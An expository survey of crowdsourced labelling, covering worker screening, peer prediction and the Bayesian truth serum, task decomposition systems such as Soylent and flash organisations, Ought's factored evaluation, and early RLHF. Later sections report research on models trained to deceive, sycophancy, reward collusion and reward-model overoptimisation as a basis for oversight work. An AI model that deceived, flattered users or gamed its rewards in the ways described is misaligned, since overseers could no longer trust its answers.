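Yang and colleagues did most of their screening before the main job. They invited only workers with more than 2,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 90 per cent, and required them to answer at least 20 test questions and get more than 75 per cent right. They then removed workers who nearly always chose the same side, including one who had picked either the first or second option 4,610 times out of 5,048. Eleven of the 300 initial candidates remained.

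Kaskov and colleagues, who used two other platforms, kept a larger share. Of the 7,765 people who began the training, 6,477 got at least three of the five practice tasks right. The 21-task exam was finished by 5,297 people, and 1,138 of them got the required 18 tasks right. After that, each task had a 10 per cent chance of being a gold question, and anyone who answered in under a second was suspended. The researchers eventually disqualified 455 workers for failing gold questions.

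The number of votes per image also varied. Each image started with three votes, and the system requested more, up to nine, until enough workers gave exactly the same answer. For 9 per cent of images, too few workers agreed even after nine votes.

Short tests are good at catching people who guess, but much worse at separating decent workers from excellent ones. On a test of 20 yes-or-no questions with a pass mark of 16, someone guessing has a 0.6 per cent chance of passing. A worker who is right 70 per cent of the time has about a 24 per cent chance, and one who is right 85 per cent of the time has an 83 per cent chance.

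A bigger limitation is that gold questions need answers nobody would dispute, so they mostly test the easy cases. Kaskov and colleagues used only unambiguous images in their exam. One of their difficult images, generated from the word "bark", shows a catlike animal emerging from the bark of a tree. They thought it could count as showing both meanings, because the animal might remind people of a barking dog. A worker could get a perfect exam score and still not know how to label this image.

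Screening labellers can also change the final labels. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets of human judgements collected for RLHF. When they removed the least consistent labellers, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts. There is no answer key for harmfulness to confirm that the new verdicts are better, though removing inconsistent labellers seems sensible.

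Sometimes very few workers pass attention checks, which are gold questions designed to be easy. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) hired 124 native English speakers with good approval rates on Prolific to find errors in AI-written hotel summaries by comparing them with the hotels' descriptions. They took more precautions than most requesters do, including running three pilot studies and paying a bonus to anyone who passed two attention checks. One check was a summary that listed views of the Hudson River for a hotel in Dubai.

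Only 24 per cent of the workers passed. Experts at the hotel-search company trivago checked 60 of the errors that workers had marked and found that 32 were not errors. The problem was worse with longer descriptions. The researchers suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a fact in the description marked it as an error, although the instructions encouraged them to use the search function. After spending almost £800, the researchers concluded that crowds were unsuitable for tasks with long inputs and potentially subjective judgements.

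The length of the input may matter less than how much of it the worker has to search. In *PLAYLISTEVAL* (Islam and Song, 2026), Mechanical Turk workers compared pairs of long answers about two video segments, each up to half an hour long. The workers all had Amazon's Masters qualification, and they passed all 40 attention checks. All three workers agreed on 126 of the 152 pairs, and Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure like kappa that works for any number of labellers, was 0.78. Of all the choices, 93 per cent matched the answer the researchers intended to be better.

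However, an AI model had already found the relevant moments in the videos, and the form highlighted every difference between the two answers. The worse answer contained more planted errors about what was on screen, such as a wrong colour or gesture. So the workers were checking a few visible facts, and most of the difficulty was in preparing the task. Schmidtová and colleagues had asked their workers to do the searching and to decide for themselves what counted as misleading.

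### When no two answers match

Yang and colleagues considered asking open-ended questions but decided against it. They expected the answers to be hard to standardise and more expensive to label, and they had already found it hard to get reliable answers even to multiple-choice questions.

*Optimizing Open-Ended Crowdsourcing* (Parameswaran, Das Sarma and Venkataraman, 2016) explains why the usual methods fail on open-ended tasks, which it defines as tasks where workers can give a very large number of different answers. Examples include transcribing a recording, drawing a box around an object and counting the people in a photograph. These tasks have a reasonably clear right answer, so the difficulties the paper describes arise even when nobody has to decide what makes a good letter or a good transit system.

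The most basic problem with taking the majority answer is that there may not be one. Ten people who transcribe the same long recording may produce ten different texts, and ten people who draw a box around the same cat will all put the corners in slightly different places.

Error rates are also very hard to estimate when a question has many possible answers. A yes-or-no question needs a confusion matrix with four cells. If workers can give any count from 0 to 99, the matrix has 10,000 cells, and no worker will answer enough questions to fill more than a few of them. Written text has far too many possible answers for a confusion matrix to be usable.

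Many tasks also have several right answers. If workers sort pictures of household objects into groups, one may sort by colour and another by shape. Both may make mistakes, so the requester has to distinguish a mistake from a different way of sorting.

The remaining two difficulties concern the design of the task. A requester can ask about a whole photograph or any part of it, and the number of parts is unlimited. She can also choose among many kinds of question. To locate a cat, for example, workers could draw a box, correct somebody else's box, or compare two boxes. She can't easily predict which of these will give the best labels for the money.

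Parameswaran and colleagues suggest three ways round the problem of combining answers. The simplest is to convert each answer to one of a short list of options. In their counting experiments, workers made almost no mistakes with fewer than 20 objects, but their errors grew quickly above that, so the researchers recorded every count of 20 or more as "20 or more". They cut any photograph that got that answer into pieces and asked workers to count the objects in each piece, cutting again where necessary. They took the median of three workers' counts for each piece and added up the medians. On a standard set of photographs of people, the simple splitting strategy was about 93 per cent accurate.

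Projection throws away information. A worker who counted 57 people and another who counted 21 are both recorded as "20 or more". The researchers ask why a requester who plans to do this wouldn't ask the simpler question instead. For counting, the loss is small, because the pieces add up to the whole. But if a requester projects an essay onto "good" or "bad", there is no similar way to recover what made it good.

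Another option is to split each answer into small pieces and take an ordinary vote on each piece. A box around a cat becomes a yes or no for every pixel, and a transcript becomes a series of words. But voting on each piece separately ignores how the pieces are related. A pixel next to a cat pixel, for example, is probably part of the cat too. A majority vote on pixels can produce a shape that isn't a rectangle and that no worker drew. This matters much less for a photograph of a cat than for a letter of condolence, where sentence-by-sentence voting could combine the opening of one letter with the ending of another, and the result might be worse than either.

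The last method keeps each answer whole and uses a program to group similar ones. It may treat the largest group as the consensus. No answers have to be discarded, and the smaller groups may reveal other reasonable ways of doing the task. But somebody has to define similarity for each new task. Overlap works well for bounding boxes, while for advice on eye surgery, a measure based on shared words might group "you should have the operation" with "you should not have the operation". Even with a better measure, the largest group only shows which opinion is most common.

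### Paying for answers nobody can check

Suppose a requester wants to know whether readers find a summary misleading. She has no correct answers with which to make gold questions, and if she pays the same for any answer, workers earn the most by clicking quickly. She could instead pay each worker according to how their answer compares with other workers' answers.

The simplest version pays two workers only if they agree. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) gives the example of the ESP game, an early online game for labelling images. Paying for agreement encourages workers to hide unusual opinions. Suppose that, on average, 20 per cent of readers find a summary misleading. A worker who felt misled by one summary might reasonably raise her estimate for it to 40 per cent. She still thinks another worker will probably say "not misleading", so her best strategy is to say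 the same.

Peer prediction, in its original form from 2005, fixes this by paying for how well an answer predicts another worker's answer. If the worker says "misleading", the requester predicts a 40 per cent chance that the next worker will agree. If she says "not misleading", the requester predicts, say, a 15 per cent chance that the next worker will feel misled. The payment depends on the logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to what the next worker really said. A worker who felt misled expects

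- 0.4 × log 0.40 + 0.6 × log 0.60 = −0.67 if she tells the truth
- 0.4 × log 0.15 + 0.6 × log 0.85 = −0.86 if she lies

so honesty pays better, provided the other workers are honest too. The requester can add a constant to make the payments positive. But she needs to know the 40 and 15 per cent in advance, and usually she won't.

The Bayesian truth serum removes that requirement. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed asking each person both for an answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. An answer scores well if it is "surprisingly common", meaning more common than people predicted:

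score for answer k = log(actual share giving k / average predicted share for k)

Suppose 30 per cent of workers say that the summary is misleading. Those workers had predicted that 40 per cent would say so, and the others had predicted 15 per cent, so the geometric mean of all the predictions is about 20 per cent. This part of the score is then about 0.4 for each "misleading" answer and about −0.1 for each "not misleading" answer, even though "misleading" is the minority view. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

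This works because people tend to take their own reaction as evidence about everyone else's. The worker who felt misled expects other people to underestimate how common her reaction is, so she expects her honest answer to be more common than they predict. Prelec proved that answering truthfully maximises a person's expected score, even if that person believes they are in the minority. The proof assumes that the group is large, that its members start from the same beliefs, and that everyone else answers honestly.

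There is some evidence that Bayesian truth serum scoring works on people. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* asked participants which brand names and scientific terms they recognised from a list in which a third of the items were invented. The scoring heavily penalised claiming to recognise invented items, and paying participants by their scores made their answers more truthful.

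### Everyone can give the same dull answer

If workers are paid only for agreeing with each other, they can all answer "good" to everything without reading anything. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) shows that this strategy is stable under its own payment rule, because anyone who gives a different answer matches nobody and earns nothing. *Informed Truthfulness* points out that in several early peer-prediction schemes, this kind of agreement paid even better than honesty.

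Workers paid for agreeing with each other can end up giving every task the same answer, even without conspiring. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) analyses workers who see quality as a matter of degree but can report only "high" or "low". Suppose everyone says "high" for essays that seem better than 5 out of 10, and one worker sees an essay that seems to be exactly a 5. If most essays are better than that, another worker will probably see this one as slightly better than a 5, so "high" is the safer answer. Once everyone reasons this way, the threshold falls to, say, 4.5, and the same reasoning keeps lowering it until workers call every essay "high". Under the paper's assumptions, paying for agreement leads workers to answer all "high" or all "low" unless the threshold starts exactly where both answers are equally likely to match another worker's.

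Researchers have proposed payment schemes that discourage uniform answers. In *Inference Aided Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Mechanism Design in Crowdsourcing* (2018), the requester's system withholds the score-based part of the pay when a warning signal flags answers as suspiciously uniform. Multi-task schemes, such as the one in *Informed Truthfulness*, reward two workers for agreeing on the same question but subtract the agreement between their answers to different questions, so a worker who says "good" to everything gains nothing.

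However, no such scheme can stop every form of collusion. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that, for a large class of payment rules, honest workers can never earn strictly more than workers who agree to swap the labels in certain ways. For example, if every worker swaps "good" and "bad", their answers contain the same information as honest ones and earn the same money. Workers are unlikely to do this, though, and a requester could detect it with a few gold questions.

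The results with real crowd workers are discouraging. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, describes the first experiment on the original peer prediction method, which Gao and colleagues ran on Mechanical Turk in 2014. Participants received a piece of information to report. Those paid by peer prediction were less truthful than those given no incentive to be truthful, because the payments encouraged them to coordinate on a false answer. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) cautions that reporting the information took almost no effort, and that the researchers told participants only the payoffs, without explaining that honesty could be a good strategy. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about jobs where the main problem is getting people to read carefully.

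### Peer prediction for language models

In 2026, researchers began testing these payment rules as training rewards for language models. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, had several copies of a model answer the same question, and used a separate, much smaller model to score them. An answer's score is how much it helps the small model predict the other answers:

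score of answer A = log P(other answer | A) − log P(other answer)

added up over all the other answers. The idea is that someone who understands a problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while a confused or dishonest answer is less useful for predicting a good one.

The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it to prefer answers that a scoring model rated high over answers rated low. This restored most of the lost accuracy, although the scoring model was about a sixtieth as large and had no access to the correct answers. Using the scoring model also worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly.

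The models wrote free-form answers, but every question came from a dataset with known solutions, such as mathematics problems and exam questions. The experiment therefore shows only that the method can find answers to questions of that kind. Qiu and colleagues prove theorems about a model that deceives on its own, and leave collusion mostly to later research.

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used the Bayesian truth serum to reduce sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. They sampled 64 responses to each true-or-false question from a small model. Each response contained an answer and a prediction of how many people would say "true". They rewarded the model for accurate predictions and for answers that were more common than predicted. Before training, adding a user's mistaken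 or misleading opinion to the question changed the model's answer 23 per cent of the time. Training reduced this to 4 per cent and raised accuracy on questions with these added opinions from 80 to 93 per cent.

The test set had only 100 questions, and the researchers trained each version once. Still, the method performed comparably to two existing methods that train on correct answers, without needing those answers itself.

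Collusion takes a slightly different form here because all 64 responses come from the same model. If the responses are unanimous and confidently predict that unanimity, they all score zero. Empty agreement is therefore not rewarded, but the model also has no incentive to abandon it. Before the responses reach unanimity, an answer can become common faster than the predictions adjust, and the score then rewards the drift towards it. In two of the training runs, the model ended up giving the same answer to every question. The swapping problem also remains, since a model that always said the opposite of what it believed would score just as well as a truthful one. Mytsyk and colleagues rely on the model starting out mostly truthful.

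Even without collusion, the truth serum rewards answers that reflect what respondents believe, and they may all believe something false. A crowd that knows nothing about eye surgery could give honest opinions about it and collect full payment. The method also needs answers that a program can count. Mytsyk and colleagues ran a second experiment with longer conversations, which they had to rewrite so that the model chose between two options at every turn.

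## Can an open-ended job be cut into small tasks for a crowd?

Parameswaran and colleagues could cut a crowded photograph into pieces because the counts for the pieces add up to the count for the whole. The parts of a piece of writing, design or advice don't add up in the same way. A sentence can be fine on its own but wrong for its paragraph. From about 2010, researchers still tried to cut such jobs into pieces small enough for one Mechanical Turk worker to do in a minute or two and for other workers to check.

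Successfully splitting open-ended jobs into small tasks would have helped with collecting training data as well as with doing the jobs. Rewriting a sentence produces a demonstration, and picking the better of two rewrites produces a preference label.

### Shortening a paragraph

In *Soylent* (2010), Bernstein, Little and colleagues describe an add-in for Microsoft Word that sent a writer's text to Mechanical Turk workers for shortening or proofreading. After working with 8,809 workers, they proposed a rule of thumb that roughly 30 per cent of the results on open-ended tasks were poor.

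When Bernstein and colleagues asked workers to correct an error-filled school essay about *Of Mice and Men*, one added a single character and submitted it. They called this type of worker, who does too little, the Lazy Turker. Another type, the Eager Beaver, does too much. One who was asked to reword a phrase replaced "dominant" with ten synonyms in a row, which made the sentence ungrammatical. The researchers thought both types were looking for a way to show that they had done the work, and the task gave them no clear one. Other workers introduced new mistakes, such as calling the novel a movie.

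The researchers' solution was a procedure called Find-Fix-Verify. One of their test paragraphs, from a blog post about the iPad, contained the phrase "are going to have to". Soylent would shorten such a paragraph as follows:

1. **Find.** Ten workers each mark text that could be shorter. The system keeps any stretch that at least two of them marked, such as "are going to have to".
2. **Fix.** Five workers see the phrase highlighted in its paragraph and can edit only the text around it. One might write "must" and another "will need to". They also vote on whether to delete the phrase altogether.
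3. **Verify.** Five workers who took no part in the Fix stage see all the rewrites. Each worker has to flag at least one for bad grammar or style and at least one for changing the meaning. The system drops any rewrite that a majority flags.

The writer then sets a length with a slider, and the program assembles the longest combination of surviving rewrites that fits.

Finding and fixing are separate steps because a Lazy Turker who could choose what to fix would always choose the easiest problem. Separating them also lets the system put five competing rewrites of one phrase to a vote as an ordinary multiple-choice question, which it could not do with ten freely edited paragraphs.

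The procedure shortened five test documents to between 78 and 90 per cent of their original length, at an average cost of $1.41 per paragraph. The workers took a median of about two minutes in total, but the median wait for people to accept the tasks was 18.5 minutes.

The checking worked less well than the final text suggests. Of 126 suggested rewrites, 37 were ungrammatical. The Verify workers removed 19 of these, along with 15 grammatical ones, so the ungrammatical share fell only from 29 to 20 per cent. (Some of the 15 may have deserved it, since workers were also voting on meaning.)

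Proofreading went better than shortening. Bernstein and colleagues counted 49 errors in another five texts. The crowd found 33 of them and corrected 29, while Word's checker found 15. Almost half of the suggested corrections were ungrammatical, but workers voted for the single best one, so each error needed only one good suggestion. Shortening needed many usable rewrites, so any bad one that got through could end up in the text.

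Many of the remaining mistakes came from the way Soylent had divided the work. In one technical sentence, two workers who couldn't see each other's edits shortened two phrases that belonged together, so the results no longer matched. Workers deleted "In this paper we argue that" from an academic introduction, where it serves a purpose. In a commentary on the paper, Kittur (2015) noted that quality could suffer when an edit covered a large area or several related places.

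Soylent also let people write their own instructions for the crowd. Workers understood the request and made an honest attempt 88 per cent of the time, but only 71 per cent of the results were flawless. Requests with two parts had the worst results. When asked to find a picture and prove that its licence allowed reuse, some workers only found a picture.

### From an outline to an article

Soylent's workers edited text whose author had already decided what to write about and in what order. CrowdForge, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University presented in 2011, let the crowd make those decisions too. Its design adapted a method that programmers use to split a computation across many machines.

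CrowdForge's encyclopedia article about New York City began with a partition step, in which a worker wrote an outline with headings such as "History" and "Geography". In the map step, several workers per heading each submitted one fact and a link to its source. In the reduce step, another worker turned the facts under each heading into a paragraph. The program then pasted the paragraphs together.

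The researchers produced five articles this way, at an average of 36 tasks and $3.26 each. They also paid eight workers $3.05 each to write a whole article alone. Fifteen other workers rated every article on its use of facts, its language, its structure and how much they liked it. The group articles averaged 4.01 out of 5 and the solo articles 3.75. The Simple English Wikipedia entry scored 3.95.

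This is a good result for three dollars, but it comes from thirteen articles, and the group articles were also two-thirds longer. The ratings measure how an article reads more than whether it is correct. New York City was also a convenient subject because the section on getting around hardly depends on the section on history, so pasting them together does little harm. The same method would work much less well for an argument or a letter of condolence, where each part depends on the others.

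One of the five articles had a bad outline, which made all the later work on it worse. The researchers tested a remedy on a different topic, the Gulf of Mexico oil spill. They collected 20 outlines and asked 20 more workers each to combine the best parts of three. In head-to-head comparisons, other workers preferred the combined outline 61 per cent of the time. This worked because outlines, unlike most finished essays, consist of separate headings that a worker can recombine.

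A harder test was to turn a paper from the journal *Science* into a newspaper article. The researchers first gave workers the whole paper and asked for the most important thing a general reader should know, but this was too much for one small task. They got usable opening paragraphs only after they replaced the paper with its abstract and added an example of an abstract with a finished opening. Two professional journalists helped set out the structure of the article. The job took 262 contributions and cost about $100.

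One of the journalists noted that seven of the first ten openings contained the main finding, that social influence helps determine which songs become hits. None mentioned the paper's other important finding, that nobody could predict which songs would. The paper's author remarked that many real reporters had missed it too.

So the crowd could write a news item, but only after experts had identified its parts and researchers had found, by trial and error, how much a worker could handle. Turkomatic, a 2012 system, was designed to let the crowd do this planning as well. A requester typed a request in ordinary language, and workers could split it into smaller jobs, which other workers could split again. According to *Collaboratively crowdsourcing workflows with turkomatic*, unsupervised planning was only partly successful. Quality improved substantially when requesters watched the plan develop,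 changed tasks and asked for new solutions.

Having the requester step in would help because splitting a job is itself an open-ended task. There are many reasonable ways to do it and no answer key for gold questions. A worker who sees one branch of the plan can't tell whether it still serves the requester's purpose, which may never have been fully written down. The requester can tell, but whenever she steps in, she does some of the work she wanted to delegate.

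### When the plan has to change

The trouble may have been the workers' lack of skill. In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams* (2014), Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues replaced untrained workers with designers, researchers and programmers from oDesk, a marketplace for freelancers. A flash team followed a workflow, a fixed sequence of tasks in which each task's output was the next one's input. For example, to turn a rough sketch into a web application, a designer drew a mock-up, a researcher listed its problems, the designer revised it, a programmer built it, and so on through user testing and a final revision.

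The researchers compared three flash teams with three teams that had the same software but planned the work themselves. All six built an acceptable party-planning app. The flash teams averaged 13 hours and 2 minutes of work, compared with 23 hours and 47 minutes for the self-managed teams, which often did things in an unhelpful order. For example, they ran their final user tests on the mock-up and never tested the software.

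The comparison had three teams on each side, so it is weak evidence about the size of the gap. The slowest flash team beat the fastest self-managed team by only 17 minutes. The result does show that a fixed plan can help in skilled work, but designers had refined this sequence of steps over many years, and a small party-planning app presented few unexpected problems.

Some of the same researchers reached a more pessimistic conclusion a few years later. In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2018), Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein followed 22 workers in six teams that used workflows to develop websites. The workflows helped the teams coordinate, but they often kept workers from changing the plan when it needed changing. 1Cademy's *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting* (2021), a page of study notes on this research, adds that people who can finish each step alone tend to think about their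 own step and not the final product. Complex work always seems to require changes of plan, so Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein inferred that crowdsourcing by workflow may be fundamentally limited for such work.

*Flash Organizations* (2017) partly tests this inference. Valentine, Retelny and colleagues first tried flash teams on more ambitious projects, and report that these "kept failing" because nobody could break the goals down completely in advance. They then built a system that gave workers roles and team leaders, and let them propose changes to the plan, which the person one level up could accept or reject.

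Three people from outside the research team used it to run projects for six weeks. One was a medical student who wanted an app for sending reports from an ambulance to the hospital. He showed a prototype to local users and found that the design did not suit the most serious cases, so the team leaders added 15 new tasks to redesign it. He also realised that the app had to comply with American medical privacy law. No specialist in that law was available on the marketplace, so he hired a security engineer in Cairo to learn the rules.

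Across the three projects, 93 workers completed 639 tasks and made 566 changes to the plans. Team leaders and ordinary workers, rather than the people in charge, made over 90 per cent of the changes. All three projects produced what they set out to make, and outside experts rated the results as at least average in quality.

The study had no comparison group. Its organisations had more freedom to change the plan than flash teams did, but they also had a hierarchy, more people and, in two cases, budgets of over $35,000. So the study shows that crowd workers can do complex work under these conditions, but not which condition mattered most. The failed flash teams are the best evidence that the freedom to change the plan mattered most, though Valentine and colleagues mention them only in passing.

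Complex work can be divided, then, since the flash organisations divided it into hundreds of tasks. A division seems to fail when nobody can revise it. Even the study of workflows led to proposals for loosening them. 1Cademy's *Supporting Adaptation in Existing Crowdsourcing Platforms* (2021) lists these proposals, which include giving workers a panic button for when they think a task needs changing and letting them return a faulty piece to an earlier stage.

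These repairs remove much of what made crowd labels cheap. Workers in a flash organisation needed to know what the others were doing, and their median task took about three hours, compared with 41 seconds on Mechanical Turk. The three projects cost $89,445 in total, or about $30,000 per finished product. A company that needed thousands of finished products as training examples could not buy many at that price.

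### Splitting up the judgement

To train a model, it may be enough for people to judge work rather than do it. Some researchers hoped that judging would be easier to divide into small tasks.

In iterated amplification, which Christiano and Amodei proposed at OpenAI in 2018, a person and a model produce the training signal together. The person first teaches the model to answer small questions. Given a larger question, the person splits it up, lets copies of the model answer the parts, and combines their answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer in one step, which makes its copies more useful for even larger questions. A person planning the defence of a computer network, for instance, might ask separately about attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two could interact.

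OpenAI tested the idea on simple algorithmic problems that its researchers already knew how to split. The test did not show whether people could find good ways to split questions about transit systems or eye surgery, or whether each piece would make sense to someone who saw nothing else.

Ought studied this with human participants. It first experimented with dividing up the work, then switched in 2019 to factored evaluation, which divides up the checking. Stuhlmüller had posed the problem of how to reward experts who know more than the person judging them, and factored evaluation was Ought's answer.

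Stuhlmüller demonstrated the method with Project Habakkuk, a British plan from the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier out of pykrete, a mixture of ice and wood pulp. Two participants read a long Wikipedia article about it. One tried to answer questions honestly, and the other tried to trick a judge who had not read the article. The judge asked whether the project could have worked and received two answers:

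- It would not have worked, because the approach had fundamental problems.
- It could have worked if military commanders had not opposed it.

Both sound plausible, so the judge asks for the best argument for preferring one of them. The reply is that the television programme *MythBusters* proved it possible to build a boat out of pykrete. One participant says this is a strong argument, and the other says that some facts refute it. The judge still can't tell who is right, but can ask whether a particular fact would refute the argument if it were true, and then whether it is true.

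The two participants now have to quote passages. One quotes a passage about pykrete being bulletproof, and the other quotes one saying that the presenters built a small boat but doubted that an aircraft carrier would work. Anyone can see that the second passage answers the question, so the judge can reject the *MythBusters* argument, which removes its support for the claim that the project could have worked.

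In training, each of these comparisons could supply a reward. A model that gave a misleading answer to the big question would have to defend it with misleading answers to smaller ones, until it gave an answer that the judge could tell was misleading. The method depends on every bad answer eventually leading to an error that a person with very little context can recognise.

### One step at a time

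Ought (2020) tested this on Roger Ebert's film reviews. Someone who had read a review wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, then supported it with quotations or with smaller claims backed by their own quotations. A second reader chose quotations that undermined each step. Each judge saw one step, without the review or the rest of the argument, and estimated how likely it was to be valid. At least four people judged every step, and the method accepted a claim only if all its steps passed.

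| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations for and against | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| An argument with smaller claims, one step at a time | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The main aim was to avoid accepting falsehoods, and by that measure the last row looks encouraging, though rejecting every claim would have scored 51 per cent. Ought also chose the rules for combining the judges' estimates after seeing the results, and picked different rules for each row. With other rules, the accuracy in the last row fell to between 55 and 67 per cent. Ought wrote that the results do not show whether adding the smaller claims made any difference.

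The judges disagreed widely about the same steps, and on average they leaned towards believing claims, even false ones. Some mistakes came from the method itself. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", which made them sound like teenagers. A reader of the whole review would have learned that they were older, since one was a college graduate, but no short quotation made that clear.

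Judges were also bad at noticing missing evidence. In another argument, the smaller claims established that Ebert was pleased a film was spreading despite a ban in China and that he had discussed its politics, but not that he was pleased its political message was spreading. He admired the film's artistic treatment of history. The second reader could answer only with quotations from the review, so they had no way to show that the evidence was missing.

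Ought hoped that larger arguments would help, and eventually wanted to check claims about whole collections of books. Simple arithmetic shows how demanding this would be. The two-level arguments had about four steps each. If judges correctly pass each valid step 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, a true claim survives four steps with probability

0.9⁴ = 0.66

If three smaller claims sit under every claim, an argument five levels deep has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 steps. The judges would have to pass each valid step about 99.7 per cent of the time for a true claim to have the same chance of surviving. More judges per step would help with random errors, but not with a case like the high-school activists, which would mislead nearly everyone who saw only the quotations.

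Ebert's reviews were also a fairly easy test, because a person could answer each question by reading one page, which is how Ought knew the right answers. Nobody can answer the question about laser eye surgery that way, and Ought never reported getting as far as questions like it with the method.

The publications listed on Ought's website show that, after the 2020 experiment, it turned to forecasting and then to Elicit, an AI research assistant that finds and summarises academic papers. Ought still favoured dividing tasks into steps that people could understand, and presented Elicit as a bet on that approach. But a product that helps people read papers does not test whether judges with little context can catch a dishonest expert. According to MapQuest's directory entry for Ought, Elicit later became an independent public benefit corporation with $9 million in venture funding.

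### From crowds to language models

Many of the same designs reappeared with language models in place of workers. In a chain, a program sends a model one small request, puts the answer into the next request, and continues until the job is done. In an early example, the research group EleutherAI used this kind of splitting to get GPT-3, a 2020 model, to complete arithmetic tasks it otherwise failed. Because arithmetic is a closed task with a known way to split it, the experiment showed that a model could carry out a plan but did not show whether it could make one.

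*Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) drew on 107 papers to work out which crowdsourcing methods might suit LLM chains, and used Soylent's text shortening as one of its cases. For example, a designer who wants varied answers can assign the same task several times or let the contributors communicate, whether they are people or models.

Some of the reasons for splitting a job disappear when a model replaces the crowd workers. Soylent kept its tasks tiny because workers earned a few cents for each, and it separated finding from fixing partly to get useful work out of lazy workers. A model can read the whole paragraph, and it can start without the 18-minute wait for workers to accept the job. It could also shorten both halves of that technical sentence together and keep them consistent.

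However, voting may be less useful with a model. Find-Fix-Verify relies on ten workers noticing different things, but ten requests to the same model are likely to miss the same things, like the workers who all mistook the same lookalikes for Burmese cats. A hundred requests might do no better than ten. A chain with fixed steps also has the weakness that Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein found in human teams, unless the program lets a later step send the work back or change the plan.

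Recent projects have divided the work between models and people, and the results seem to depend heavily on which of them does the searching. Crowd workers did badly in a 2025 project by Schmidtová and colleagues, where they had to search hotel descriptions themselves, but did well in a 2026 project by Islam and Song, where they only had to verify what a model had found in videos.

The tasks and the workers differed too, so this is not a clean comparison. But it fits what Bernstein and colleagues had concluded from Soylent, that crowd workers are better at checking suggestions than at producing them. Workers who check a model's suggestions also depend on its search. If the model overlooks a moment in the video, they have nothing to verify, and they are in the same position as Ought's judges, who could not see what the quotations had left out.

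## Can people's preferences stand in for a specification?

People who cannot write down what makes a good summary can usually say which of two summaries is better. Soylent relied on this when its workers voted on rewrites of a phrase, but each vote affected only that phrase. RLHF uses thousands of such votes to train a reward model, which can then score outputs that no labeller has seen.

Researchers first developed the method for simulated robots and Atari games. According to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), 5,000 labels took roughly five hours of human work, or less than four seconds per label, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. Labelling text takes longer because the labeller has to read it.

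### From a choice to a score

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for advice about a date at the beach the next day. RLHF could use the post as follows:

1. The model writes two summaries. Summary A mentions a date at the beach with a girl he met a few days ago. Summary B mentions that it is his first ever date, that they are cycling there and that he is nervous.
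2. A labeller reads the post and both summaries, and picks B.
3. Researchers train a reward model on many such choices, so that it gives higher scores to the summaries labellers picked.
4. The model writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring summaries more likely.

The researchers can then collect labels on the improved model's summaries and repeat the process.

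A label records only which summary won, but the reward model has to produce a number. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, connects the two:

P(labeller prefers B to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(B) − r(A)))

where r(A) and r(B) are the scores. If the scores are equal, the predicted chance is 50 per cent. If B scores 1 point higher, it is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73 per cent. A gap of 2 points gives 88 per cent, and a gap of 3 gives 95 per cent.

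Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. The loss for each label, which training tries to reduce, is

−log P(the labeller's choice)

If B scores 1 point higher than A and the labeller picks B, the loss is 0.31. If the labeller picks A instead, the loss is 1.31, and training changes the scores more, narrowing the gap.

The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 points to the score of every answer to a question would change nothing. A high score means that labellers would probably prefer the answer to the alternatives, though all of the answers may be bad. For example, labellers can still produce a usable preference label by comparing two false answers about laser eye surgery.

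In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried asking labellers to rate outputs from 1 to 10, but good labellers used the scale differently. Scores also drifted during training as labellers got used to the model's changing outputs.

The reward model learns from a limited range of outputs, and its scores can become meaningless outside that range. Researchers therefore usually subtract a penalty when the trained model moves too far from the original:

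R = r − β × log(p_new / p_old)

Here p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the trained and original models give to the same output, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues used a β of 0.05 in their main runs. A summary that had become a thousand times as likely would lose 0.05 × log(1,000), or about 0.35 points.

They also tested the effect of further training. At first, labellers liked the summaries more. Then the summaries got worse while the reward model predicted that they were still improving, and eventually it tended to give higher scores to the summaries that labellers liked less.

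### Four early experiments on language

Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to the language model GPT-2, using labellers from the data company Scale AI. In two of their tasks, the model continued a passage from a book in either a happy or a vividly descriptive way. Training with only 5,000 labels per task produced continuations that labellers preferred to the original model's 88 per cent of the time for happiness and 86 per cent for description.

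Summarising went less well. After training on 60,000 labels, the model had mostly learned to copy. It copied whole sentences 71 per cent of the time when summarising Reddit posts and 98 per cent of the time when summarising news articles. Labellers preferred its Reddit summaries to human-written ones in 96 per cent of cases, but they slightly preferred the first three sentences of the post to the model's summary.

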